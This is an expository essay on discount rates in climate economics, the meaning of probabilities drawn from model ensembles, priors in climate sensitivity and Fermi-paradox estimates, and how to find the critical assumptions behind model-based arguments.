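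The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η measures aversion to inequality, which determines how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth twice as much to someone who consumes half as much, and if η is 2, four times as much. When consumption grows by g a year, the value of an extra dollar falls by about η·g a year. *Reviewing the Stern Review Again* (Quiggin, 2006) corrected a newspaper article that had missed this part of the formula. Someone who sets δ near zero can still discount future money, because the people who receive it will probably be richer.

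Of the three numbers, only g is a forecast. Measurements of the atmosphere or the economy cannot determine how much weight people born in 2100 deserve. But δ can be partly factual. Some economists who reject any preference for earlier generations still set it at 0.1% to allow for the risk of human extinction. That rate implies a nearly 10% chance of extinction per century, and better evidence about the risk would be a reason to change δ.

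### Stern and Nordhaus

In 2006 the British government published the *Stern Review*, a report on the economics of climate change led by the economist Nicholas Stern. It recommended strong and immediate action, costing about 1% of the world's yearly output. Nordhaus's DICE model had long supported a slower start, with controls that tighten over several decades. The table shows the settings Stern and Nordhaus used in this period, and the effect of replacing one of Stern's values with Nordhaus's.

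| Settings | δ | η | g | Discount rate | Value today of $1 trillion of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 billion |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's δ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $63 billion |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's η | 0.1% | 2 | 1.3% | 2.7% | $70 billion |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's g | 0.1% | 1 | 2% | 2.1% | $125 billion |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $5 billion |

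The same damage is worth about fifty times as much today at Stern's discount rate as at Nordhaus's. η has nearly as large an effect as pure time preference, which gets most of the attention. Stern and Nordhaus also disagreed about growth, which is a forecast rather than a value judgement, and switching from Stern's figure to Nordhaus's halves the value by itself. The three changes reinforce one another, because a higher η increases the effect of growth on the discount rate.

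In *Accounting for well-being*, Dasgupta (2006) used figures from Nordhaus to test how far ethics explained the disagreement. The estimated harm from a ton of carbon was $13 in DICE and $310 in the *Review*. With the *Review*'s δ, DICE gave about $150. Changing this one ethical setting raised the DICE estimate more than elevenfold, but the *Review*'s figure was still about twice as high. Dasgupta concluded that the case for immediate action followed more from the *Review*'s assumptions about fairness between generations than from the new climate science it stressed. He noted that William Cline had used almost the same ethical settings in 1992 and had also found that aggressive cuts were worthwhile.

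His figures also show that factual assumptions affect the estimate. With δ still low but a slightly more alarming worst case, DICE's estimate rose from $150 to $400, above the *Review*'s own.

### Ethics or markets

Stern defended his settings on moral grounds, arguing that people should not count for less because they are born later. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2007) objected that the *Review*'s conclusions depend on combining a near-zero δ with a particular η, and do not hold under assumptions that match actual interest rates and savings.

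His position also has an ethical argument behind it. If investments earn 5.5% a year, $5 billion invested today grows to more than $1 trillion in a century. Spending $50 billion today to prevent $1 trillion of damage a century from now would therefore leave future people worse off than investing the same money would. The argument works only if someone actually invests the money, keeps it invested for a hundred years and passes the proceeds to the people harmed by warming. It also assumes that returns stay high in a damaged climate.

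Defenders of the ethical approach add that market rates reflect what living people choose to do with their own money, and that people not yet born have no say. Nordhaus can measure interest rates, but the claim that they should guide decisions about other people's lives is a value judgement.

Someone who works from market rates is also fairly free to choose δ and η, as long as the resulting discount rate matches the market. In 2006, Dasgupta reported that Nordhaus used a δ that started at 3% and an η of 1, which gives an initial rate of 5% if growth is 2%. Nordhaus's later values, 1.5% and 2, give 5.5%. Someone who thinks all generations deserve nearly equal weight can't adjust δ to offset a change in η, because that view keeps δ close to zero.

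Dasgupta accepted Stern's δ but attacked his η. He argued that setting η at 1 means caring rather little about inequality, and so demanding large sacrifices from people today for much richer descendants. He imagined an economy in which investment earns a steady 4% a year. With Stern's values for δ and η, the optimal growth rate of consumption is (4 − 0.1)/1, or 3.9% a year. Capital would grow by 4% a year if people saved all their income, so they should save 3.9/4, or 97.5%, of it. People in Britain were saving about 15%. Dasgupta called the result absurd and rejected the setting of η that produced it. If η were 3, the optimal saving rate would be about 33%.

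This is a sensible way to test an ethical number, since few people know in advance what they think about η. But the result also depends on Dasgupta's imagined economy, which has no technical progress and no diminishing returns to capital. In the standard growth model, with productivity rising by 2% a year and a third of all income going to capital, Stern's settings imply saving about a third of income, which is well above what people actually save but not absurd.

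Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, doubted the *Review*'s very low rate but also thought economists were much less sure of the right one than they admitted. Such doubt strengthens the case for action more than one might expect. Suppose rates of 1.4% and 5.5% are equally likely. The average value today of the $1 trillion is then $127 billion. This corresponds to a single rate of about 2.1%, well below the midpoint of 3.45%, because the value at the high rate adds almost nothing to the average. This reasoning is fairly secure when the doubt concerns future returns on investment. Averaging over moral views in the same way needs a further argument, because a 50% chance that a moral view is correct is a much stranger quantity than a 50% chance of a particular return.

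### Whether sensitivity analysis helped

Dasgupta complained that the *Review* had not tested its conclusion against other values of η, and he pointed out that a higher value could raise or lower the urgency of action. For example, if δ is 0 and consumption per person grows by 2% a year for a century, an extra dollar at the end is worth 14 cents today when η is 1 and 2 cents when it is 2. If there is also a 5% chance that consumption instead falls to half its present level, the dollar is worth 23 cents when η is 1, 22 cents when it is 2, and 40 cents when it is 3. A higher η gives less weight to extra consumption by descendants richer than us and more to extra consumption by poorer ones, so its effect depends on how likely disaster is.

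Stern's team soon published a sensitivity analysis in a postscript, but the argument continued. Tol and Yohe (2009), in *The stern review*, built a simple model that reproduced the *Review*'s damage estimates, and found that these estimates were very sensitive to pure time preference, the time horizon, and aversion to risk and inequality. Both sides mostly changed one assumption at a time.

Andrea Saltelli and Béatrice d'Hombres criticised both Stern's team and its opponents in a 2010 article. According to *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, they argued that neither side had designed a proper sensitivity analysis and that both took highly uncertain numbers at face value in calculations spanning two centuries. They accused both sides of understating the uncertainty in their inputs because honest ranges would have left the results indeterminate. They also thought that each side seemed to be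 using a model to project a moral position it already held.

They were right about the method, because changing one input at a time misses the effects of combined changes. But varying everything together would not have settled the dispute, since any probability distribution for δ would itself express a moral opinion. Analysts can instead vary all the factual inputs together and repeat this for each ethical position. Readers can then see what the evidence implies for someone who shares Stern's values and for someone who shares Nordhaus's.

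### Putting expert opinion into DICE

Drupp and three colleagues surveyed experts about these settings in *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues used answers from 173 of those experts in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets* (2020). The median δ was 0.5% and the median η was 1. At 2% growth, those values give a rate of 2.5%, between Stern's and Nordhaus's.

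DICE calculates how much to save and how fast to cut emissions to maximize the discounted total of everyone's well-being. The discount settings therefore change the simulated future as well as its score. By this time Nordhaus used a δ of 1.5% and an η of 1.45, and his optimal path led to 3.5 °C of warming by 2100.

Hänsel and colleagues summarised the experts' views in two ways. For the median view, they ran DICE once with the median δ and the median η. For the median path, they ran it once with each expert's δ and η and took the median result for each year. They also updated the model's climate equations and raised its estimate of damage at 3 °C of warming from 2.1% to 6.7% of world output. In addition, they revised the assumptions about other greenhouse gases, technology that removes carbon dioxide from the air, and how fast emissions can fall. The table gives the optimal warming by 2100.

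| Version of DICE | Nordhaus's settings | Median path | Median view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.5 °C | 3.0 °C | 2.4 °C |
| New climate equations and damage estimate | 2.2 °C | 2.0 °C | 1.7 °C |
| All updates | 2.0 °C | 1.8 °C | 1.4 °C |

Hänsel and colleagues report that the discount settings had the largest effect of any single update, but their figures show that this depends on the comparison. In the original model, adopting the median view lowers optimal warming by 1.1 °C, while adopting the median path lowers it by only 0.5 °C. The factual updates together lower it by 1.5 °C under Nordhaus's discounting. The effect of the discount settings also shrinks from 1.1 °C in the original model to 0.6 °C in the final version.

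In the updated model, the best policy holds warming to about 2 °C even with Nordhaus's values. People with different values would still disagree about whether to hold it to 1.5 °C and how much to spend. The harm from a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 is $82 with Nordhaus's settings and $208 with the experts' median view, and 95% of the experts' settings give figures between $17 and $520.

Of the runs that use individual experts' settings, 76% keep warming in 2100 below 2 °C and 32% keep it below 1.5 °C. These percentages reflect the experts' opinions about discounting, not the chance of meeting either target. Hänsel and colleagues justify using medians by analogy with voting, but the people surveyed are specialists in discounting, and the survey mixed answers about what the rate ought to be with answers about what rate people's behaviour implies.

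*Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, a later comparison published in 2023, states its finding in its title. The Ramsey formula shows one way people can agree on a rate while disagreeing about ethics. With growth at 2%, someone who gives all generations equal weight (δ = 0) and sets η at 1.5 gets a rate of 3%, and so does someone who sets δ at 1% and η at 1. If growth slowed to 1%, the first person's rate would be 1.5% and the second's 2%.

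### Official rates

Governments have to choose a discount rate even if the debate over it is unresolved. In November 2023, the White House budget office adopted a standard rate of 2% for evaluating US regulations. A January 2025 executive order required the office to withdraw that guidance and restore the 2003 version, which uses 3% and 7%. At 2%, $1 trillion of damage a century from now is worth $138 billion today, compared with $52 billion at 3% and just over $1 billion at 7%.

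All three American rates come from market returns, the 2% and 3% from government bonds over different periods and the 7% from private capital. Officials who base the rate on observed behaviour must therefore still choose which behaviour to use, and from which decades. The 2003 guidance allows a lower rate as an extra test where a rule affects future generations.

The British Treasury uses the Ramsey formula. The 2022 edition of its *Green Book*, still in force in 2025, set pure time preference at 0.5%, added 1% for the risk of catastrophe, and took η as 1 and growth as 2%, which gives a discount rate of 3.5%. It used lower rates for effects more than thirty years away. Germany's environmental guidance has at times used a carbon cost of around $200 a ton, close to the result for the median expert view.

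### Growth against the risk of extinction

The parameter η also matters for a question that involves no discount rate. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones, the economist who developed the 1995 model of ideas, asks how long a society should run a technology that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. In his simplest example, AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of human extinction each year. Society can stop using AI at any time, which ends both the growth and the risk.

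Jones starts from the estimate that people value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI then brings a gain worth 10% of a year's consumption and a 1% risk of death, which is an expected loss worth 6%, so going ahead is worthwhile at first. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them but staying alive matters just as much, so the value of life rises relative to consumption. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the gain and the expected loss are then equal.

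How soon this happens depends on η. If η is 1, society should run AI for 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is 33%. If η is 2, the value of life rises much faster, and society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total chance of extinction of about 4%.

The answer reverses if society has to accept or refuse all 40 years together. With η at 1, people should accept a risk of up to 40% in exchange for a 55-fold rise in consumption, so a 33% risk is acceptable. With η at 2, they should accept at most 14%, and that limit would hardly rise even if consumption became infinite, because the well-being they can get from consumption has a ceiling. Two people who agree on AI's dangers and its effect on growth could therefore give opposite answers because they choose different values of η.

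Jones also finds that the answer is less sensitive to η if AI makes people live longer. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does, so even people with a high η should then accept considerably larger risks. Whether AI would produce such medical advances is a factual question, and for someone who sets η at 2, it matters more than how rich AI could make them.

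## Whether a share of runs is a probability

Jones's calculation takes a 1% yearly risk of extinction as given. Modellers who have no such number often run an ensemble and count. If 40% of the runs end in some outcome X, they may report a 40% chance of X. That step needs three further premises:

1. The ranges express justified credence. Credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1. The analyst has to draw each value of a setting as often as the evidence warrants believing in it.
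2. The dependence between settings is right. If two quantities tend to be high together in the world, they have to be high together in the ensemble.
3. The model's structure is right, so that a given combination of settings really would lead to the outcome that the model calculates.

If all three premises hold, the share of runs equals the credence the analyst should have in X, apart from sampling error. With 1,000 runs, that error is about three percentage points either way. More runs reduce the error but don't make the premises more likely to be true.

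If X has a 40% probability when a model's equations are right, someone who is 70% confident in those equations can only place X's probability between 28% and 58%. The lower figure is 70% of 40% and assumes that X never happens if the equations are wrong. The upper figure adds the remaining 30% and assumes that X always happens in that case. The million runs of World3 did not narrow this kind of range, because they all used the same equations.

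Dependence between settings can matter as much. In the table of nine growth runs, three reach 1,000 within 60 years. Suppose a high basic growth rate g always comes with a low k, perhaps because fast growers use up the easy gains sooner. Then only three of the nine combinations can occur. They take 100, 69 and 66 years to reach 1,000, so the share that does so within 60 years falls from a third to zero.

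### Even sampling is not neutral

The premise about ranges causes the most trouble. Analysts with little evidence often draw a setting evenly from its range. Doing so is still an assumption, because the resulting probabilities depend on how they express the setting. Suppose an analyst knows only that a quantity takes between 1 and 10 years to double. If the analyst draws the doubling time evenly, the chance that it is below two years is (2 − 1)/(10 − 1), or 11%. A colleague with the same information might instead draw the rate evenly, from 0.1 to 1 doublings a year. A doubling time below two years is a rate above 0.5, so the chance is now (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.1), or 56%.

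Drawing the logarithm evenly removes this conflict and gives 30% either way, but the result still depends on the endpoints. If the longest possible doubling time is 100 years instead of 10, the 30% becomes 15%.

Climate researchers met this problem when estimating climate sensitivity, the warming from doubled carbon dioxide. Several groups had started from a uniform prior. A prior is the distribution an analyst assumes before taking a set of observations into account. Annan and Hargreaves, in *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?*, point out that a uniform prior from 0 to 20 °C assigns a 70% probability to a true value above 6 °C, a belief that hardly any climate scientist held. They also show that a rule of always using a uniform prior on the quantity being estimated cannot be consistent. If an instrument measures a quantity X as 2, with a standard error of 0.5, a uniform prior on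 X gives a 2.3% chance that X is above 3, while a uniform prior on X⁴ gives a 7.8% chance that X⁴ is above 81, although the two claims are equivalent.

### Replacing best guesses with distributions

Single best guesses can mislead more, so these problems are not a reason to go back to them. The standard example concerns the Fermi paradox, the conflict between expecting many civilisations in a galaxy with so many stars and having detected none. People usually estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the fraction of habitable planets on which life appears.

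*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) illustrates the danger of relying on best guesses with nine factors whose product is the chance that a given star has a detectable civilisation. If the best guess for each factor is 0.1, the product is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 civilisations on average. The chance of an empty galaxy is then about e^(−100), or 3.7 × 10^(−44). If each factor is instead unknown and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, its average is still 0.1 and the average number of civilisations is still 100, but the chance of an empty galaxy is over 21%.

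The average stays high because in a few draws most factors are large and the galaxy holds thousands of civilisations. The median draw gives only about nine. Multiplying best guesses gives the average but doesn't show the many draws in which several factors are small at once.

The example treats the factors as independent. If all nine were always equal to each other, the chance of an empty galaxy would rise to 28%, and the average number of civilisations to 5,120. If the factors tended to offset each other, the spread would narrow instead.

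For their main result, Sandberg and colleagues gave each factor of the real Drake equation a distribution meant to reflect current scientific knowledge. They found a 52% chance that humanity is alone in the Milky Way and a 38% chance that it is alone in the observable universe, even though the average number of civilisations in the Milky Way was about 27 million. After they updated on the absence of any sign of other civilisations, these chances rose to 53 to 99.6% and 39 to 85% respectively, depending on how much weight one gives that evidence.

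### What the result depends on

Most of the uncertainty is about how readily life begins. Sandberg and colleagues gave its rate a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on about one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. A galaxy of 100 billion stars can offset a rate 11 powers of ten below the centre. But 11 powers of ten is only 0.22 standard deviations, and 41% of the curve lies below that point. The observable universe can offset roughly 23 powers of ten, or 0.46 standard deviations, and 32% of the curve lies below that point. The table repeats this calculation for different standard deviations, with every other factor at its most favourable value.

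| Standard deviation, in powers of ten | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4% | 0.0002% |
| 20 | 29% | 13% |
| 50 | 41% | 32% |
| 100 | 46% | 41% |

So the conclusion depends on being uncertain about the origin of life by tens of powers of ten, rather than just a few. Sandberg and colleagues base this wide spread partly on the enormous number of ways a protein can fold. A critic who rebuilt their calculation found that choice poorly explained. When the critic instead took the range for the origin of life from published estimates, as with the other factors, the chance of being alone in the universe fell to 0.004%. With a range of 1% to 100% for the fraction of planets that develop life, and somewhat more generous values for other factors, the chance of being alone in the galaxy was 6%.

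The critic also complained that the method is biased because a fraction can't exceed one but can be arbitrarily small, so every new doubt lowers the answer. That seems to just describe what ignorance about a fraction is like. A better complaint is that analysts can always think of another factor to multiply by.

Radio silence is not very puzzling even in the critic's version. Its median is about 10,000 civilisations, or one for every ten million stars if the galaxy has 100 billion. At the density of stars near the Sun, a sphere containing ten million stars has a radius of about 840 light years, which is too far for most signals. Silence would still be puzzling if civilisations spread from star to star.

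The critic's minimum of 1% rests on the argument that life must begin easily because it appeared early on Earth. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) recounts that Brewer's 2008 reanalysis traced much of this argument's force to an unintentionally informative prior. With a prior spread over many orders of magnitude, the early start is only weak evidence that life begins easily. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) adds that if intelligence usually takes billions of years to evolve, only planets where life began early will have observers, which also weakens the evidence.

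Balbi and Lingam (2023) show in *Beyond Mediocrity* how little we can infer from the existence of life on Earth about p, the chance that life appears on a habitable planet. They took three priors for p, with 10^(−15) as the lowest value allowed, and updated each on the single fact that at least one habitable planet in the galaxy has life. The table gives the value that p exceeds with 95% credence if the galaxy has 10,000 habitable planets.

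| Prior | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform in p | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Uniform in the logarithm of p | 5.4 × 10^(−15) | 5.5 × 10^(−5) |
| Uniform in 1/p | 1.0 × 10^(−15) | 3.6 × 10^(−15) |

The evidence changes the middle row by a factor of about ten billion and barely changes the others. The top and bottom rows still differ by a factor of more than ten trillion.

Some researchers argue for a prior on general grounds. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) favours one that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed in 1932, which puts most of its weight close to 0 and 1. The argument is that an unknown compound dropped into many identical beakers of water will probably dissolve in nearly all or nearly none, since dissolving in half would take finely balanced conditions. In *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*,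 Lacki (2016) instead bases his prior on our ignorance of how many separate conditions intelligence requires. It extends to probabilities far smaller than one over the number of atoms in the universe. It favours the view that we are isolated, though he warns against confidence in that conclusion. Both arguments depend on a choice about how to represent ignorance, and a reader can reasonably reject either.

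### A share of runs read as a likelihood

In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) model each habitable planet as moving at random between having no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age" in which it sends and receives signals. They drew 100,000 combinations of eight settings and calculated, for each, the highest chance that a signal from within 500 light years has reached Earth in the past 65 years. If one star in ten has a habitable planet, that chance is at most 5% in 45% of the combinations. They treat the share of such combinations as the probability that the paradox holds, although they call the ranges of their settings "certainly arbitrary".

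How often contact occurs in their runs depends partly on an arbitrary choice of sampling scale. They drew the length of the Space Age evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 10,000 years, so a third of the runs have Space Ages longer than 1,000 years. Drawing it evenly in years would raise that share to 90% and make contact more common. They also used a logarithmic scale for the time that life takes to appear, from a million to ten billion years. Drawing that time evenly in years would raise the share of runs above a billion years from 25% to 90% and make contact rarer. Nothing in the paper favours one scale over the other for either setting.

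Even if the ranges were beyond dispute, the chance of silence would be the average of each run's own chance of silence across all runs, not the 45%. Sandberg and colleagues reached 21% in their illustration by averaging this way. Spahn and Teufl instead count a run with a 30% chance of contact against silence, even though silence is the more likely result in that run.

### How hindcasts reweight settings

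Observations can correct a poor choice of ranges. After a hindcast, the analyst multiplies each run's weight by its likelihood, the probability of the actual observations if that run's settings were true. The analyst then divides each result by the total so that the weights add up to one again. This is Bayes' theorem, and Moore and colleagues used a version of it to fit their climate-social model to opinion polls and carbon prices.

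When k is 0, the growth equation gives an A of 1.65 after ten years if g is 0.05, 2.72 if g is 0.1 and 4.48 if g is 0.15. If these values of g start with equal weights and somebody measures A at ten years as 2.5, with a standard error of 0.5, the weights become 21%, 79% and almost zero.

The same measurement narrows the possible settings much less when k can vary too, because a higher k can make up for a lower g. All three settings in this table give an A of 7.39 in year 20.

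| k | g | A in year 10 | A reaches 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.111 | 2.86 | 90 years |
| 0 | 0.100 | 2.72 | 69 years |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 2.59 | 55 years |

A measurement in year 20 multiplies their weights by the same number, so it doesn't change the relative weights the analyst gave them beforehand. Measurements in year 10 would help only if they were accurate to within a few per cent. Hydrologists call this situation equifinality. It is common in large models, which often have dozens of settings and only a few independent facts about the past to determine them.

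Estimates of climate sensitivity have the same difficulty. Satellites measure how much extra heat the Earth sends back to space for each degree it warms, and sensitivity is about 3.7 divided by that number. The measurements can barely distinguish a sensitivity of 20 °C, which corresponds to 0.185, from one of 50 °C, which corresponds to 0.074. Annan and Hargreaves therefore found that the upper end of the estimate depended heavily on whether a uniform prior stopped at 10, 20 or 50 °C. When they used a prior based on an earlier survey of experts, the satellite data gave a 90% range of 1.2 to 3.6 °C. A prior with a much fatter tail, which put a 15% probability on values above 6 °C, widened this only to 1.3 to 4.2 °C.

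Results that agree across different priors can still be wrong, because an error in the data or in their interpretation affects all of them. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a 90% range of 2 to 5 °C for climate sensitivity, higher than Annan and Hargreaves had estimated.

According to *Another Look at Confidence Intervals* (2014), the prior generally matters less as data accumulate, and matters most where a parameter could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) is a favourable case. It projects 1.5 °C of further warming by the end of the century, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 2.1 °C, and these figures did not change when very vague priors replaced its moderately informative ones. But the projection assumes a particular path of emissions, and the range does not account for how probable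 that path is.

### Probabilities for emissions scenarios

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of emissions to 2100 and declined to say how likely any of them was. The next year, the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that people who plan for climate change need to know how likely the severe cases are, and that if experts give no probabilities, users with less knowledge will make up their own.

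Two of the scenarios' creators, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, replied in the same journal. Natural scientists can often base probabilities on repeated measurements, but future emissions depend on choices that people haven't made yet and that the forecast may influence. They feared that probabilities from experts would hide the uncertainty rather than express it.

Their point about choice is strong when the forecast's user is also the one choosing. A government deciding on a carbon tax gains nothing from a probability that it will adopt one. The point is weaker for matters outside the user's control, such as other countries' policies or the cost of solar panels. Schneider was also right that users would assign probabilities themselves. In 2001 Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the scenarios as equally likely and published a 90% range for warming. Under that rule, a storyline gains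 weight whenever another team writes a scenario for it, and one of the IPCC's four storylines had 17 of the 40 scenarios.

The same argument arose over RCP8.5, the highest of four pathways that climate modellers adopted around 2011, again without assigning probabilities. Many studies called it "business as usual", and readers took it for the expected future. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in 2020 that it had become highly unlikely, partly because it requires coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended it the same year, arguing that total emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of the pathway and that it was still useful for projections to mid-century. Both claims can be true, because fifteen years of agreement are weak evidence about coal use in the 2080s. The three growth settings likewise agree in year 20 and then separate.

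### Ranges of credence

An analyst who thinks the evidence supports neither 11% nor 56% for the doubling time can decline to choose. Philosophers call this view imprecise credence. It treats a person's state of belief as a set of probability distributions, and "between 11% and 56%" gives the lowest and highest values from those distributions. Elmar Kriegler applied the idea to climate-economy models in a 2005 doctoral thesis. In the debate over AI 2027, one commenter argued that intuition can't fix even a central estimate for events without precedent, and that the range should be wider when there is less precedent. Another objected that this amounts to refusing to state a median.

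Such a range is enough to make some decisions but not others. Suppose a town puts the chance of X between 11% and 56%, and could build a barrier that prevents $100 million of damage if X happens. The barrier is worth building under every distribution in the set if it costs $10 million, and under none of them if it costs $60 million. If it costs $30 million, it is worth building only under the distributions in which the chance of X exceeds 30%.

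The usual reply is that the town must still build or not build, and that not building at $30 million means acting as if the chance were below 30%. A rule for breaking the tie reintroduces the weights. For example, if the council judges each option by the distribution under which it does worst, it will build at any cost up to $56 million, as would someone who is sure that the chance is 56%.

Annan and Hargreaves use bets to argue for single-number probabilities. Someone who holds both of the inconsistent probabilities for X and X⁴ should be willing to pay 0.97 for a bet that returns 1 if X is below 3, and 0.07 for one that returns 1 if it is above. Together the bets cost 1.04 and return 1 whatever happens. This argument works against someone who uses two precise numbers for the same claim, but not against someone who holds a range. With a credence of 92.2 to 97.7% that X is below 3, a cautious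 bettor would pay at most 0.922 for the first bet and 0.023 for the second, so buying both would not guarantee a loss.

In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga identified a different weakness. If the same person is offered the first bet at 0.95 and then the second at 0.03, they may turn down both, because each has an expected loss under some distribution in the set. Yet together the bets cost 0.98 and are certain to return 1. Elga concluded that credences should be precise. Defenders of ranges can answer that people should consider the two offers together, which is good advice when they know the second is coming.

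A published forecast often needs only the range and the break-even value, which is 30% here. Readers can then see whether their own credence would change the decision.

### Futures written by language models

*Agentic World Analysis (AWA)* (Zeng, Voinov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates futures without claiming any probabilities for them. In place of equations, it uses language models that play stakeholders and experts. In the test case, the Dutch dispute over nitrogen pollution from farms, simulated farmers, officials, campaigners and media argue until a simulated minister decides on a policy. Three expert agents assess the policy's effects over the next five years, and another agent writes two alternative futures that differ in how one major uncertainty turns out. The program picks one at random, unless a user chooses, and begins the next round. Three rounds cover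 2026 to 2041.

The researchers had Claude, a language model, evaluate the results. It generated a warning that the output is "scenario inference, not probability estimates", which they printed with approval. The same text also contains a warning against drawing conclusions from the stable endings of both published storylines, since the branches left out include a collapse of government and direct rule by the European Union.

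The warning will matter more if others scale the method up. Zeng and colleagues envisage generating many storylines in parallel and sorting them into clusters, and people will then be tempted to treat each cluster's share of the runs as its probability. With two branches per round and a random choice between them, each of the eight possible paths through three rounds would turn up in about an eighth of the runs, however implausible it was. Testing the method on past events could in principle correct these shares, but the language models' training data probably includes accounts of those events. Zeng and colleagues note that a fair test starting in 2019, for example, would need a model trained on nothing written later, which would be very expensive to build.

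## Inferring what an argument depends on

An analyst who can't defend any probabilities for a model's settings can still use the model to find out what an argument depends on. The reasoning has four steps:

1. The model represents the argument.
2. The argument's conclusion reverses when assumption X changes within a defensible range.
3. The conclusion survives defensible changes in the other assumptions.
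4. So the argument depends on X.

X is then a critical assumption, as continuing technical progress was in the dispute over World3. Any of the first three steps can go wrong.

### Testing the premises

A modeller who turns an argument into equations usually adds claims that nobody made. The biologist Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, discusses the proposition that species with a high natural growth rate, r, have smaller populations on average. Biologists could derive it from the logistic equation,

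dx/dt = r·x·(K − x)/K

where x is the size of the population and K is the number that the environment can support. Levins traced the result to a side effect of the equation. A high r makes a population recover faster when it is below K, but also makes it crash faster when it is above K, and nobody had intended the second effect when defining r. Adding a term for deaths from predators, −p·x, can reverse the result. The population then settles at K·(1 − p/r). If K is 1,000 and p is 0.1, that means 500 animals when r is 0.2 and 800 when r is 0.5, so the faster breeders are more numerous.

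The second premise depends on what counts as defensible. In the small growth model, A reaches 1,000 after 69 years at the central settings. A claim that it will get there within 75 years fails if g is below 0.092 or k is below −0.024, with the other setting at its central value. If the evidence allows any g from 0.05 to 0.15, then g is a critical assumption. With the same equation and claim, g is not critical if the evidence allows only 0.095 to 0.105, because A then always reaches 1,000 in 66 to 73 years.

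### Factors that the model leaves out

A sensitivity analysis shows no influence for a factor that isn't in the model. This result comes from how somebody wrote the program and is not evidence about the factor's influence in the real world.

Adding detail to a model can make an omission worse. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, gives the example of a model in which plants need "nutrients", which is vague but true. Replacing that variable with zinc and magnesium makes the model more specific, but leaving out nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium is then a serious misrepresentation.

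One remedy is to add the missing factor to the model, with a coefficient that can be zero. The growth equation dN/dt = r·N, for example, becomes dN/dt = r·N + α·N², where α is the strength of crowding. Levins warns against treating zero as just another value of α. With r at 0.1, the population levels off at 1,000 if α is −0.0001 and at 100,000 if α is −0.000001, but it grows forever if α is zero.

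The analyst can then ask how strong the factor would have to be to overturn the conclusion. If crowding slows A's growth in this way, A won't reach 1,000 within 75 years if it would level off below about 2,240. The conclusion that it will therefore depends on A having no limit below that level, which somebody can investigate. This method works only for omissions that people have thought of.

### Assumptions that matter only together

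Suppose the claim is instead that A reaches 1,000 within 110 years. Lowering g from 0.1 to 0.07 gives 99 years, and lowering k from 0 to −0.1 gives 100, so the claim still holds after either change alone. Making both changes gives 142 years, and the claim fails. An analyst who tests one assumption at a time will find no critical assumption and may call the claim robust, even though it holds only if at least one of the two settings stays near its central value.

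*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) quotes Charles Peirce's advice that philosophical reasoning should resemble a cable of many slender fibres rather than a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link. Searching for single critical assumptions suits arguments that are structured like chains. When an argument is more like a cable, removing any one assumption makes no difference, although removing several may make the argument fail.

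Analysts therefore have to test combinations. *The Exploratory Modeling Workbench* (Kwakkel, 2017) lists finding critical combinations of assumptions as a proper use of a model under deep uncertainty. Wonderland's 43 parameters form 903 pairs, which are few enough to test, and 12,341 sets of three. For larger sets, scenario discovery is more practical than testing each one.

### When the evidence makes no difference

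An analyst can also replace a piece of evidence with an absurd value and run the model again. When a reader reran AI 2027's forecast with a starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds, its most common date hardly changed, because the forecast assumed that each doubling of the horizon would take less time than the last, and that assumption nearly determined the date.

Sometimes a model's result should not depend on its starting value. With r at 0.1 and K at 1,000, logistic populations that start at 10 and 500 are both at about 1,000 after 150 years. Climate projections for 2100 depend very little on this week's weather, and nobody cites it as evidence for them. The problem arises when someone presents a measurement as the basis for a conclusion that would have been the same without it. The argument then needs evidence for whatever does determine the result, such as K or the shape of the curve.

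### What agreement between models can establish

A conclusion is robust if it holds under every setting and structure in a stated set. Levins proposed looking for such conclusions because he thought a complete model of an ecosystem would be useless. It might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, many of which would each take a lifetime to measure. He recommended building several simple models that share one biological assumption but simplify everything else differently. If they all give the same result, it probably doesn't come from the simplifications.

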